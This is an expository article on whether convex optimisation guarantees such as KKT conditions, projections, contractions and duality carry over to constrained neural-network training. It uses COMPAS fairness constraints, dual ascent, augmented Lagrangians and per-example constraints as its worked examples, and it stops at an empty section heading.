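# Whether convex optimisation guarantees transfer to trained neural networks

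## The convex results and the conditions they need

Convex optimisation minimises a bowl-shaped function over a set with no dents or holes. Its theory is unusually complete. Mathematicians can prove that a candidate answer is the best available, that a correction keeps a point inside the permitted set, or that repeating an update leads to the same answer from any starting point.

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts them by gradient descent, which repeatedly computes the slope of a loss (a measure of error on example data) and moves the weights a small step downhill. Many applications also require the trained network to respect limits. For example, Lanzillotta, Albisani and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach*, consider networks that insert a watermark into an image while keeping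 the visible distortion of each image under a threshold. To enforce such limits, researchers often use three tools from convex optimisation: the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, projections and contraction mappings. The main assumption of the theorems behind these tools is convexity, which an ordinary network does not satisfy. The network may still behave well, but the evidence for that has to come from a proof under other assumptions or from experiments.

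### Convexity and feasibility

An optimisation problem has a variable x, an objective f(x) to minimise, and constraints on x, which are inequalities gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 or equalities hⱼ(x) = 0. A point is feasible if it satisfies every constraint. The constraint violation is the amount by which a point misses a constraint, so a point with gᵢ(x) = 0.3 violates gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 by 0.3.

A set is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. A disc is convex and its rim alone is not. A function is convex if its graph never rises above the chord between two of its points, which in symbols means

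f(tx + (1 − t)y) ≤ t f(x) + (1 − t) f(y)

for all x and y and every t between 0 and 1. In a convex problem the objective and the inequality functions are convex and the equalities are affine (linear plus a constant). The feasible set is then convex too.

The main benefit of convexity is that every local minimum is a global one. *Introduction and Convexity* (2026), lecture notes from the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, proves this in a few lines. Suppose x* has the lowest objective among nearby feasible points, but some distant feasible point y has a lower one. Every point on the segment from x* to y is feasible, and by the chord inequality every point on it other than x* has a lower objective than x*. Some of those points lie arbitrarily close to x*, which contradicts the assumption. This matters for gradient descent because the algorithm uses only local information, the slope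 at its current point.

The gradient need not be zero at a constrained minimum. *Constrained Optimization over Closed Convex Sets* (Chen, 2024) gives the example of f(x) = x on the interval from 2 to 3, where the minimum is at 2 and the gradient there is 1. A minimiser x* of a differentiable f over a convex set satisfies the first-order condition ∇f(x*)·(y − x*) ≥ 0 for every feasible y, which means that no feasible direction leads downhill. If f is also convex, any point that satisfies this condition is a global minimiser.

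### The KKT conditions

The KKT conditions do the same job when the constraints come as formulas. They go back to work by William Karush in 1939. Each inequality gets a Lagrange multiplier λᵢ, a weight that expresses how hard the constraint pushes back, and the weighted sum L(x, λ) = f(x) + Σ λᵢgᵢ(x) is the Lagrangian. (Equality constraints add similar terms, with multipliers of either sign.) Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel, in *Convex Optimization*, list four conditions:

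1. Primal feasibility, gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every i: the point breaks no constraint.
2. Dual feasibility, λᵢ ≥ 0: a multiplier can penalise a violation and can never reward one.
3. Complementary slackness, λᵢgᵢ(x) = 0: a constraint with room to spare exerts no pressure.
4. Stationarity, ∇f(x) + Σ λᵢ∇gᵢ(x) = 0: the pull of the objective and the push of the constraints cancel.

A feasible point for which such multipliers exist is a KKT point. In Chen's example the constraints are 2 − x ≤ 0 and x − 3 ≤ 0, and x = 2 is a KKT point with multipliers 1 and 0, since 1 + 1·(−1) + 0·1 = 0. The first multiplier is also the rate at which the best value improves as the lower limit is relaxed. Relaxing that limit from 2 to 1.9 improves the best value by 0.1, a rate of 1.

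Not every minimiser is a KKT point. TTIC's *Lagrange Multipliers and KKT* (2026) gives the example of minimising x subject to x² ≤ 0. Only x = 0 is feasible, so it is the minimum, but the constraint has zero gradient there and no multiplier can cancel the objective's gradient of 1. A constraint qualification is a condition that rules out such cases. Lanzillotta and colleagues use a common one, linear independence, which requires the gradients of all binding constraints (those that hold with equality) to be linearly independent at the point. Any local minimum that satisfies it is a KKT point, whether or not the problem is convex. The condition can be hard to satisfy for a network with one constraint per training example, because it fails when two identical examples both have binding constraints, or when there are more binding constraints than weights.

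In the other direction, being a KKT point proves global optimality if the problem is convex. With the multipliers held fixed, the Lagrangian is then a convex function of x, so stationarity means that x* minimises it. For any other feasible y,

f(x*) = L(x*, λ) ≤ L(y, λ) ≤ f(y).

The equality follows from complementary slackness, and the last step holds because each λᵢgᵢ(y) is zero or negative. Only the middle step needs convexity. Without it, the gradient can also vanish at a saddle point or a maximum.

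For any multipliers λ ≥ 0, the minimum of L(x, λ) over x is a lower bound on the best feasible value. This is weak duality, and it holds for every problem. The duality gap is the difference between the best feasible value and the largest such bound, and strong duality means that the gap is zero. Slater's condition, which Morton Slater introduced in 1950, requires a point that satisfies every inequality constraint strictly. For a convex problem with a finite best value, it guarantees strong duality and the existence of multipliers that attain the largest bound. Every minimiser is then a KKT point, so Slater's condition is a constraint qualification for convex problems, but it does not guarantee that a minimiser exists.

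Convexity alone does not guarantee a zero duality gap. TTIC's counterexample is to minimise e⁻ˣ subject to x²/y ≤ 0 with y > 0. The constraint forces x = 0, so the minimum is 1. But the best lower bound from Lagrange multipliers is 0, because a large x with a far larger y brings both terms of the Lagrangian close to 0.

Slater's condition does not guarantee a zero duality gap when the problem is not convex. Relying on it alone is the more tempting mistake for neural networks, since a strictly feasible set of weights is often easy to find. Consider minimising −x² for x between 0 and 2, subject to x ≤ 1. The point x = 0 is strictly feasible, and the best feasible value is −1, at x = 1. The best bound from any multiplier is −2, at λ = 2, so the gap is 1. At that multiplier the Lagrangian equals −(x − 1)² − 1, and the solution x = 1 is its maximum. Dual ascent, the training method that alternately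 minimises the Lagrangian and raises the multipliers of violated constraints, would jump between x = 2 (infeasible) and x = 0 (feasible but poor) and never settle at 1. Choosing between those two points with equal probability satisfies the constraint on average and gives an average objective of −2, which equals the best dual bound.

### Projection and contraction

The projection of a point onto a set is the nearest point of the set. If the set is convex and closed (it contains its boundary), there is exactly one such point. Yu (2021), in *Projected Gradient*, credits Bunt and Motzkin in the 1930s with the converse, that if every point has a unique projection onto a set, the set must be convex. The rim of a disc, for example, is not convex, and the disc's centre has no unique projection onto it because every point of the rim is equally near.

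Projection onto a closed convex set also never increases distances. This follows from an angle condition in the lecture slides *Projected Gradient Descent*: if z is the projection of x, then (x − z)·(w − z) ≤ 0 for every w in the set. Let p and q be the projections of x and y. Applying the condition to p with w = q and to q with w = p, then adding, gives ‖p − q‖² ≤ (x − y)·(p − q), and so ‖p − q‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ by Cauchy–Schwarz. The result fails for the rim of a disc, which is not convex, because two points very close together on either side of the centre project to opposite sides of the rim.

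Some projections have simple formulas. Projecting onto a ball centred on the origin rescales any point outside the ball so that its length equals the radius. For the probability simplex, the set of non-negative vectors whose entries sum to 1, TTIC derives the projection from the KKT conditions. The projection subtracts a common threshold from every entry and replaces negative results with zero, with the threshold chosen so that the total is 1. For example, the vector (0.9, 0.6, −0.2) has threshold 0.25 and projects to (0.65, 0.35, 0).

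The Lipschitz constant of a map is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. A projection onto a convex set has a constant of at most 1. A contraction is a map from a space to itself whose constant K is strictly below 1. Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a contraction that sends a closed set into itself has exactly one fixed point there (a point that it leaves where it is), and that repeated application from any start in the set converges to it. *Advancing the Understanding of Fixed Point Iterations in Deep Neural Networks* (Ke, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the error after t steps as at most Kᵗ/(1 − K) times the length of the first step. The proof bounds the remaining distance with a geometric series, since each step is at most K times as long as the one before.

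Without strict contraction, the iteration may not converge. UW-Madison's course notes *Fixed-Point Methods* give the example T(x) = −x, which preserves all distances and has the fixed point 0, but flips sign forever from any other start. K must also hold across the whole set. Ke and colleagues show that a network that feeds its output back in as input can contract separately on several regions and so have several fixed points, with the starting point determining which one it reaches.

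Gradient descent repeatedly applies the map T(x) = x − γ∇f(x), where γ is the step size. Whether T is a contraction depends on the curvature of f. The function f is L-smooth if its gradient has Lipschitz constant at most L, and μ-strongly convex if f(x) − (μ/2)‖x‖² is convex. For a twice-differentiable function, the two conditions together mean that the curvature in every direction lies between μ and L. *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (Garrigos and Gower, 2023) proves the contraction by differentiating T. The derivative is I − γ∇²f(x), where ∇²f is the matrix of second derivatives, so the error in a direction with curvature v is multiplied by 1 − γv. For γ ≤ 1/L, all these factors lie between 0 and 1 − γμ, and T is a contraction with constant at most 1 − γμ. With μ = 1, L = 10 and a step of 0.1, the constant is 0.9, and 50 steps reduce the distance to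 the minimum to about half a per cent of its initial value. Larger steps can make the error grow. For example, a step of 0.25 multiplies the error in a direction of curvature 10 by −1.5 each time.

Projected gradient descent takes a gradient step and then projects back onto the allowed set. Projection never increases the distance between two points, so the combined map contracts with the same constant as the gradient step. If x* is a fixed point, it is the projection of x* − γ∇f(x*), and the angle condition becomes −γ∇f(x*)·(y − x*) ≤ 0 for every allowed y, which is the first-order condition from before. This last argument requires the set to be convex but not f, so it also applies to a network whose weights are projected onto a convex set. There it establishes only the first-order condition, which does not guarantee global optimality when the loss is not convex.

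### A network with two weights

Even a network with two weights can have a non-convex loss. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight a and the result by a weight b, and is trained to output 1 for the input 1. Its output for this input is f = ab, and the loss is (ab − 1)²/2. The loss is 0 at both (a, b) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1). If it were convex, it would be at most 0 at their midpoint (0, 0), but it is 1/2 there.

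The loss is convex as a function of the output, but the map from weights to output makes it non-convex in the weights. The same map can make constraints non-convex. Requiring an output of at least 1 is a convex constraint on the output. In terms of the weights, it becomes ab ≥ 1, which describes two separate regions in opposite quadrants of the plane. Both minima satisfy this constraint, but their midpoint violates it by 1.

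The gradient, (ab − 1)·(b, a), vanishes at the origin. Since there are no constraints, the origin is a KKT point, although its loss is 1/2 and the minimum is 0. The curvature there is +1 along the line b = −a and −1 along the line b = a. By the same formula, 1 − γv, a step size of 0.1 scales small displacements from the origin by 0.9 along the first line and by 1.1 along the second, so the update does not contract. Runs from (0.01, 0.01) and (−0.01, −0.01) end at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), a hundred times as far apart as they began. A run that starts exactly on the line b = −a, say at (0.5, −0.5), converges to the origin.

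Smoothness also fails, because the curvature grows with the weights and no single L bounds it over the whole plane. Starting from (10, 10), the same step size of 0.1 moves the weights to (−89, −89), and they then diverge.

Gradient descent can still converge without convexity. Garrigos and Gower also treat the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, under which the squared length of the gradient is at least 2μ times the excess loss (the loss minus its lowest possible value). If a smooth function satisfies this condition, gradient descent shrinks the excess loss by a factor of 1 − γμ per step, whether or not the function is convex. In the two-weight network, the squared gradient length is 2(a² + b²) times the loss, so the PL inequality holds wherever a² + b² ≥ μ and fails only near the origin. Garrigos and Gower note that sufficiently wide networks can satisfy versions of the condition on bounded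 regions. The PL condition is still a strong assumption, because it makes every point with zero gradient a global minimum.

Recent work on language models shows how much such a proof has to assume. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, study a method that tunes a model on preferences between its own fresh answers. They show that its original objective is strongly concave (the equivalent of strong convexity when maximising) in a small ball around the starting weights. Adding a penalty for drifting from a reference model extends this to a larger bounded ball, and they prove global convergence there when the weights are projected onto that ball after each step. The proof covers log-linear models, in which the features are fixed and only a final layer learns. For general models they prove only that the method approaches a stationary point,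 which they state does not imply global optimality. TTIC calls the objective in language-model training "highly nonconvex" but notes that AdamW, the default optimiser, descends from a method that came out of convex theory, so an algorithm can evidently be useful where its convex guarantees don't apply.

### Where a constraint applies, and what a guarantee covers

How much of the convex theory applies to neural networks depends a good deal on what is constrained. A constraint can apply to the weights, such as a cap on their overall size. The optimiser updates the weights directly, so if the allowed set is convex, projecting them onto it after each step ensures that they satisfy the constraint, however irregular the loss is. A separate argument is needed to show how the cap affects the network's behaviour.

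A constraint may also be pointwise, meaning that it applies to the network's output for each input separately. The set of permitted outputs is often convex, and the network can then end in a projection layer that puts every output inside it. Without that layer, training has to find weights that produce permitted outputs, and the set of such weights can be nonconvex, like ab ≥ 1, or much more complicated.

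The constraint may instead apply to average behaviour over data, for example a limit on the difference between the rates at which a lending model approves two groups of applicants. This is called an expected constraint, and it is the kind that multiplier training usually handles. Because it limits only the average, individual cases can exceed the limit. If harm scores run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.1 on the average allows one answer in ten to score 1, provided the rest score 0.

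"Guarantee" can also mean that the optimiser converges, that the constraint holds on the training data, or that it holds on new inputs. Even when everything is convex, the optimiser can converge to a point that violates the constraint. Suppose the task is to minimise (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1, and a programmer replaces the constraint with a fixed-weight penalty, (τ/2)·max(0, x − 1)², in the loss. Gradient descent with a small step converges to a unique point, which violates the constraint by 2/(2 + τ). This is 0.5 for τ = 2 and 0.02 for τ = 98, and it is never zero. Conversely, if an algorithm projects the weights after every step to satisfy a cap, they satisfy it even if training never converges.

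Lanzillotta and colleagues address the missing feasibility by raising the penalty weight without limit and solving each successive stage more accurately. Under a constraint qualification and other standard assumptions, they prove that the limit points are feasible KKT points of the training problem. This theorem covers the first two claims, but only in the limit, and any actual run stops at a finite penalty. They state explicitly that constraints on training data guarantee nothing on new inputs, and that the same is true of ordinary penalties. KKT conditions on a training set contain no information about examples outside it. A claim about new inputs needs either a statistical argument from the sample to the population or an architecture, such as one with a final projection, that enforces the constraint on every input.

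## A fairness constraint trained with Lagrange multipliers

Researchers often enforce fairness by training with Lagrange multipliers. In *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024) trained a network to predict whether a criminal defendant will reoffend, while limiting how much the prediction depends on the defendant's gender and race. They used the COMPAS data, which the news organisation ProPublica published to examine a risk score also called COMPAS. The network was small, with two layers, 64 nodes and smooth S-shaped activations, but its training problem was still not convex in the weights.

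The objective is the cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the outcome that occurred. Each constraint concerns one change to a protected attribute, such as replacing "Male" with "Female" and leaving every other entry unchanged. The average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, must be at most 0.001 between the predictions before and after the change. A shift from 49% to 51% has a divergence of about 0.0008, so the limit is tight on average. Because it applies only to the average, it would still allow the prediction for one defendant in a hundred to move from 50% to 71% if nothing changed for the rest.

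A network that ignored gender and race would satisfy all these constraints with room to spare, so feasible weights are easy to find. It is harder to find accurate weights that use the permitted sensitivity without exceeding it. Elenter and colleagues say that hiding the protected attributes from a model does not make it insensitive to them, because other features correlate with them. Their constraint does not address this either, since it changes only the protected entry and holds the correlated features fixed.

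### Dual ascent and its oscillation

Let ℓ₀ be the objective and ℓᵢ the average divergence under change i minus the limit, so that each constraint reads ℓᵢ ≤ 0. The Lagrangian of a network f is L(f, λ) = ℓ₀(f) + Σ λᵢℓᵢ(f). Dual ascent runs as follows:

1. Set every multiplier to 0.
2. Hold the multipliers fixed and train the network to minimise L(f, λ).
3. Measure each ℓᵢ and replace λᵢ with max(0, λᵢ + ηℓᵢ), where η is a step size.
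4. Return to step 2.

In the first round the network trains for accuracy alone. If it is too sensitive to gender, the gender multiplier rises and the next round penalises that sensitivity more heavily. If the network more than satisfies a constraint, that constraint's multiplier falls, though never below zero.

For a fixed network, L is a linear function of λ, with slope ℓᵢ in the direction of λᵢ. The dual function g(λ) is the lowest value of L over all networks. It is therefore a minimum of linear functions, which makes it concave however irregular the network is. Step 3 moves the multipliers uphill on g. With small steps and accurate minimisation, they get close to the peak, where g equals the dual value. This guarantee does not cover the networks that step 2 produces along the way.

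In the COMPAS run, the network kept violating constraints after the training accuracy had levelled off, about halfway through. From then on, each constraint, with one exception, was violated in 30–45% of iterations, and at least one was violated in 85% of them. The second figure is higher because different constraints failed at different times. Stopping at a random moment in that period would probably have produced an infeasible network.

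### Two predictors and a coin-flip

A much smaller problem shows the cause. Suppose only two predictors are available. Predictor A has a loss of 0 and violates the constraint by 1. Predictor B has a loss of 1 and satisfies the constraint, with a constraint value of −1. Only B is feasible, so the lowest feasible loss is 1. The Lagrangian is λ for A and 1 − λ for B, and the dual function is the smaller of the two. Its maximum is 1/2, at λ = 1/2, so the duality gap is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

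Dual ascent with a step of 0.1 picks A until the multiplier reaches 0.5, where A and B tie. If it breaks the tie in favour of A, the multiplier rises to 0.6, B then has the lower Lagrangian, and picking B brings the multiplier back to 0.5. From then on A and B alternate, so half the iterations are infeasible. Smaller steps keep the multiplier closer to 0.5, but the constraint value still jumps between +1 and −1.

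A fair coin flip between A and B has an expected constraint value of 0 and an expected loss of 1/2, which equals the dual value. No other choice attains the dual value while meeting the constraint on average. Picking A with probability p gives an expected constraint value of 2p − 1, so meeting the constraint requires p ≤ 1/2. The expected loss, 1 − p, is then at least 1/2, with equality only at p = 1/2.

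Without convexity, convergence proofs for dual ascent usually rely on randomised predictors. Andrew Cotter and co-authors, among others, proved a guarantee in 2019 for a network drawn at random from the training sequence. The guarantee holds on average over the draw, so any single network in the sequence may violate the constraints. Elenter and colleagues object that a deployed system would have to store a growing collection of networks, and that randomness makes its decisions harder to explain. Two defendants with identical records could get different predictions because the system drew a different network for each.

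In a convex problem, one can average the successive solutions instead of drawing one at random. The same reasoning does not justify averaging the weights of a neural network. In the two-weight network of the previous section, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are both solutions, but their average, (0, 0), is not.

### Convexity over functions

A better option than the coin-flip is to average A's and B's outputs on each input, which gives a single deterministic predictor, C. Cross-entropy and KL divergence are both convex in the predicted probabilities, so with constraints of this kind C does at least as well as the coin-flip, with a loss of at most 1/2 and a constraint value of at most 0. The duality gap arose only because C was not among the available predictors.

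Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, turned this idea into a bound. They compare the network problem with the same problem over a much larger set of functions. For convex losses, that set can be any convex set that contains every function the network can represent. For each function in the set, the network can represent one within a distance ν, called the parametrisation gap and measured as a root-mean-square difference in output. Enough neurons can make ν as small as desired, but it is hard to determine for a given network.

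The proof starts by tightening the constraints. Suppose that the objective and the constraints change by at most M times the distance between two functions. Tighten every limit by Mν and solve the problem over functions. Some network lies within ν of the solution, so its constraint values are at most Mν higher, which makes it feasible for the original limits. Its loss is also at most Mν higher. Over functions the tightened problem has no duality gap, so its best value equals its best dual bound, attained at some multipliers λ̃. This bound exceeds the network's own dual value by at most Mν‖λ̃‖₁, where ‖λ̃‖₁ is the sum of the multipliers, because restricting the minimisation to networks can only raise the dual function. Adding the two errors gives

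duality gap ≤ Mν(1 + ‖λ̃‖₁).

This result concerns only the optimal value, and dual ascent could still return an infeasible network. Elenter and colleagues bound the constraint violation as well. A short argument explains why their bound contains a square root. Suppose that two networks f₁ and f₂ both minimise the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers, as A and B did. If the objective is μ-strongly convex in the outputs, the average of f₁ and f₂ has a Lagrangian at least (μ/8)‖f₁ − f₂‖² below theirs. Some network lies within ν of this average, and its Lagrangian is at most Mν(1 + ‖λ‖₁) higher than that of the average. No network can do better than f₁ and f₂, so

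(μ/8)‖f₁ − f₂‖² ≤ Mν(1 + ‖λ‖₁).

The distance between tied networks is therefore at most proportional to √ν, and so is the difference between their constraint values. At the maximum of the dual function, some mixture of the tied networks satisfies the constraints on average. If they all have nearly the same constraint values, then each one nearly satisfies the constraints, so there is no need to choose among them at random.

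Elenter and colleagues prove more than this, namely that every such network has constraint values close to those of the best function in the larger set. For m constraints, the difference is at most

M[1 + κ(1 + Δ)] · √(2mMν(1 + ‖λ‖₁)/μ),

where κ measures how ill-conditioned the problem is, and Δ is the larger of the two multiplier sums for the network problem and the function problem. The best function is feasible, so this is also a bound on the violation.

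The bound is loose for practical purposes. With one constraint, multipliers that sum to 1 and every other constant equal to 1, it is 6√ν. Guaranteeing a violation below 0.001, which is as large as the COMPAS limit itself, would require ν below about 3 × 10⁻⁸. The theorem is more useful for its qualitative prediction that larger networks should oscillate less.

### The assumptions and the test

The theorem has five conditions:

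1. The objective and constraints are convex and Lipschitz as functions of the network's output, and the objective is strongly convex. For cross-entropy this means that predicted probabilities must stay away from 0, where the slope of −log p is unbounded.
2. Some function satisfies every constraint strictly, and with more room than any minimiser of the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers. This is a stronger form of Slater's condition. In the COMPAS problem, a function that ignores gender and race meets it, provided that no minimiser is wholly insensitive to one of the changes.
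3. The network class has parametrisation gap ν.
4. The objective and constraints are smooth, again as functions of the output.
5. At the best function, the gradients of the constraints are linearly independent. Elenter and colleagues concede that practitioners have less control over this condition than over the others.

These conditions apply to a network that exactly minimises the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers. To cover dual ascent, Elenter and colleagues also assume that each round ends within some error ρ of the global minimum of a non-convex function. This error appears alongside Mν under the square root, as does a term for the multipliers' step size. They defend the assumption by citing evidence that training often gets close to a global minimum, including proofs for some very wide networks, but an ordinary training run comes with no proof that it has done so. Their result also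 applies to the round whose multipliers give the highest dual value, which may not be the last, and it does not account for sampling error.

The authors tested the theory by comparing three COMPAS predictors: a network trained without constraints, the last iterate of dual ascent, and a randomised predictor that draws a network at random from the later part of training for each prediction. The unconstrained network was slightly more accurate and less fair. The last iterate and the randomised predictor had similar accuracy and constraint satisfaction. This is compatible with the 85% figure, which counts violations of any size, because a network can violate a constraint in most iterations without ever missing it by much.

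They also varied the model's capacity, and the violation fell by up to a factor of ten as capacity rose. This agrees with the theorem, though they changed capacity by compressing the input data with a random linear map rather than by adding or removing neurons. Both tests used one dataset and one small network.

### Constraints that are not convex even over functions

The averaging argument works for the KL constraint because that constraint is convex in the outputs, but many other fairness rules are not. Suppose a lender approves every applicant with a positive score and may approve at most half of them. One scoring function gives two applicants scores of 3 and −1, and another gives them −1 and 3. Each function approves one applicant, but their average gives both a score of 1 and approves both. Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable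 Concept Classes*, point out that limits on error rates, recall and coverage have the same difficulty. A larger network does not remove it, because the requirement itself is non-convex.

A common response is to train with a convex substitute for the rule, but Rahimi and colleagues argue that satisfying the substitute does not, in general, guarantee that the original rule holds. Under the COMPAS constraint, for example, a shift in predicted probability from 49% to 51% produces a divergence of only 0.0008 but crosses the 50% line. A network whose predictions all lay that close to the line could satisfy the limit of 0.001 and still reverse its yes-or-no prediction for every defendant when the gender entry changed.

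The duality gap can be zero even for non-convex rules. Instead of averaging A and B, one can splice them, using A for some inputs and B for the rest. If no single input has positive probability, a theorem of Lyapunov guarantees a split with a loss of 1/2 and a constraint value of 0, which matches the coin-flip but uses a fixed rule instead of chance. Records made up only of categories and counts do not meet the theorem's condition. Spliced functions can change sharply between neighbouring inputs, and a class that contains all of them is too large to learn from data. Rahimi and colleagues therefore use kernel classes, which consist of smoother functions that can approximate any splice. They prove that one can estimate the optimal value of such a problem to any accuracy with enough data.

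Finding a feasible predictor is harder. Each slope of the dual function at its peak is an average of the tied predictors' constraint values, and no single predictor need have those average values. For each possible slope at the peak, Rahimi and colleagues measure the distance to the closest constraint values of any tied predictor. They call the largest of these distances the closure-realisation gap. In the example with A and B, the slopes at λ = 1/2 range from −1 to +1, but the only constraint values are −1 and +1. A slope of 0 is at distance 1 from both, so the gap is 1, which is also the amount by which A violates the constraint. When the dual function has a single slope at its peak, all tied predictors have the same constraint values and the gap is zero.

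Under further assumptions, they prove that as the dataset grows, the learned predictor's constraint violation ends up no larger than this gap. They also construct a problem with a gap of 1/4 where a learner that picks the wrong one of two tied solutions violates the constraint by exactly 1/4 in the limit. That figure depends on how fast the function class grows with the data, since faster growth would let the learner imitate a splice and reduce the violation.

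These results concern kernel classes and require exact global minimisation of the Lagrangian. They do not contradict Elenter and colleagues' theorem, whose constraints are convex over functions. But the kernel classes in the counterexample can approximate any function, yet a constraint violation of 1/4 remains. So for approval rates and error rates, a large network's flexibility is not enough to justify using the last iterate.

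### The augmented Lagrangian

Another approach changes the Lagrangian to remove the tie. The augmented Lagrangian, which R. Tyrrell Rockafellar developed for non-convex problems in 1974, adds a quadratic term with weight α. A constraint with value ℓ contributes λℓ + αℓ² when 2αℓ + λ > 0, which holds for every violated constraint. Otherwise it contributes the constant −λ²/(4α).

In the two-predictor problem with λ = 0 and α = 2, the augmented Lagrangian is 2 for A and 1 for B. B is then the only minimiser, the dual value rises to 1, and the duality gap is zero. The same change fixes the previous section's example of minimising −x² between 0 and 2 subject to x ≤ 1, where the ordinary Lagrangian had its maximum at the solution x = 1. With λ = 2, the augmented Lagrangian near the solution is −1 + (α − 1)(x − 1)², which has its minimum at x = 1 if α > 1.

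Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025), in *AL-COLE*, apply the method to constrained learning and prove that the duality gap is zero whatever the parametrisation gap. They assume an objective that is bounded below, a closed set of allowed weights, and continuous and bounded losses. They also assume that the weights that nearly satisfy the constraints and have a low enough loss form a closed and bounded set. To show that finite multipliers attain the dual optimum, they further assume that the functions are twice continuously differentiable, that the gradients of the binding constraints are linearly independent at the solution, and that the Lagrangian curves strictly upwards there in every direction the binding constraints leave open. If training also minimises each augmented Lagrangian with an error that shrinks to zero, and the multipliers stay bounded and approach their optimum in a suitable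 sense, the networks themselves approach feasibility and optimality, without averaging or a random draw.

Boero and colleagues acknowledge that the independence and curvature conditions are hard to check and say that researchers typically assume them. The curvature condition fails for many networks. In the two-weight network, multiplying a by t and dividing b by t leaves the output ab unchanged, so every solution lies on a curve of equally good solutions, along which the curvature is zero. The same problem occurs at any solution where the weights can vary continuously without changing the network's function. In the two-weight network the curves are also unbounded, so the compactness condition fails too unless the weights are capped. Rahimi and colleagues object that the penalty weight needs tuning alongside the multipliers and can make the problem numerically ill-conditioned.

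Boero and colleagues compared the two methods on COMPAS, using the same hyperparameters for both. The augmented method had steadier multipliers and a slightly more accurate final network. Flipping the gender entry changed that network's prediction in 1.5% of cases, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary method's final network. A randomised predictor, which draws at random from the ordinary method's networks, had accuracy and fairness comparable to the augmented method's final network. The ordinary method's final network was therefore clearly less fair than the randomised predictor, whereas Elenter and colleagues had found the two similar on the same data. Whether the final network from ordinary dual ascent is good enough seems to depend on details of the training run.

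### Multipliers or a fixed penalty

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues against avoiding these difficulties by adding the constraint to the loss with a fixed weight. It considers linear penalties, which amount to a Lagrangian with fixed multipliers. In a convex problem that satisfies a constraint qualification, a penalty weight equal to the optimal multiplier makes the constrained solution a minimiser of the penalised loss. In a non-convex problem, a weight that does this may not exist.

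Their example is to minimise (1 + y²)cos x, with x between 0 and π/2, while keeping (1 + y²)sin x below a limit. If the limit is 0.6, the solution has y = 0, sin x = 0.6 and an objective of 0.8, and its multiplier is 0.75. With any penalty weight below 1, including the correct multiplier, the minimum of the penalised objective is at x = π/2, where the original objective is 0 but the constraint value is 1, well over the limit. With any weight above 1, the minimum is at x = 0, which is feasible but has an objective of 1. The problem behaves like the choice between A and B, even though the solution and a range of other compromises are available.

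An adjustable multiplier alone does not solve this example. Ramirez and colleagues report that plain gradient descent–ascent, which alternates single gradient steps on the variables and on the multiplier, fails too, because the Lagrangian curves downwards in x. Simultaneous steps can also circle around a solution, as the section on language-model fine-tuning explains. Ramirez and colleagues recovered the solution with the augmented Lagrangian and with νPI, an update rule that damps the multiplier's oscillations, so their case for multipliers is strongest for these modified methods.

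They also trained a classifier that had to assign at least 70% of its predictions to one of two equally common classes. With every penalty weight below 2 the classifier violated the constraint, and with every weight above 2 it put all its predictions in a single class. At exactly 2 it assigned 76% to the required class. Multiplier training found the right solution over a wide range of step sizes, with a multiplier of 1.9975, almost exactly the penalty weight at which the penalised classifier's behaviour switches.

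That run used proxy constraints, a technique from Cotter and colleagues. A percentage of predictions changes in jumps as the weights change, so it has no useful gradient. The weight update therefore uses a smooth substitute, while the multiplier update uses the true percentage. The multiplier keeps rising as long as the real constraint is violated, even if the substitute is inaccurate. This partly answers Rahimi and colleagues' worry about substitutes, because satisfying the substitute no longer counts as success. It does not guarantee that the final network satisfies the real constraint.

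The more practical argument for multipliers is that they need less tuning. In another example, at least half of a network's weights had to be zero. A search over penalty weights took five training runs after the two that set its starting range, while Ramirez and colleagues say that a constrained method can do it in one. Penalty weights also have no natural units, whereas a constraint level such as 70% has an obvious meaning. With several constraints, each penalty weight affects all the others. Multiplier methods still need a step size, and the fixes for oscillation add more settings, but Ramirez and colleagues found that a broad range of step sizes often works.

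Ramirez and colleagues also acknowledge that networks which satisfy a constraint on the training data often violate it on new data. As a partial remedy, Cotter and co-authors proposed updating the multipliers on held-out examples while training the weights on the main dataset, so that the network cannot lower its multipliers merely by memorising the training set.

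## Constraints that must hold for every input

An expected constraint can hold while some inputs fail badly. A network with a constraint value of −0.02 on 99% of inputs and +1.5 on the other 1% has a mean of 0.99 × (−0.02) + 0.01 × 1.5 = −0.0048, so it satisfies the expected constraint. With two constraints, every input can violate one of them even though both hold on average. If half the inputs have values of −2 on the first constraint and +1 on the second, and the other half have +1 and −2, both averages are −0.5.

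A pointwise constraint does not allow such trade-offs between inputs. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that must satisfy a constraint with probability one over the data distribution while minimising an average loss. In one example, changing an applicant's gender may alter a credit prediction by at most a fixed amount, for every applicant. The COMPAS constraint in the previous section limited only the average change.

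### One multiplier per data point

On a training set, a pointwise constraint becomes a separate constraint for each of the N examples, and each one gets its own multiplier. The Lagrangian is the average loss plus

(1/N) Σ λₙ ℓ(f, zₙ),

where ℓ(f, zₙ) is the constraint value of network f on example zₙ. Dual ascent raises an example's multiplier for as long as the network violates the constraint on that example, so training puts more and more weight on the hardest examples.

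For the whole population, the multiplier is a function λ(z) of the data point z. Its optimal value is the rate at which the best loss would improve if the limit at z were relaxed, divided by how often z occurs. If relaxing the limit for one group of inputs improves the loss at a rate of 2, the group's average multiplier is 4 when it makes up half the data and 200 when it makes up 1%. Large multipliers therefore mark inputs that matter a lot to the solution and that a sample may easily miss.

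### Why uniform convergence is not enough

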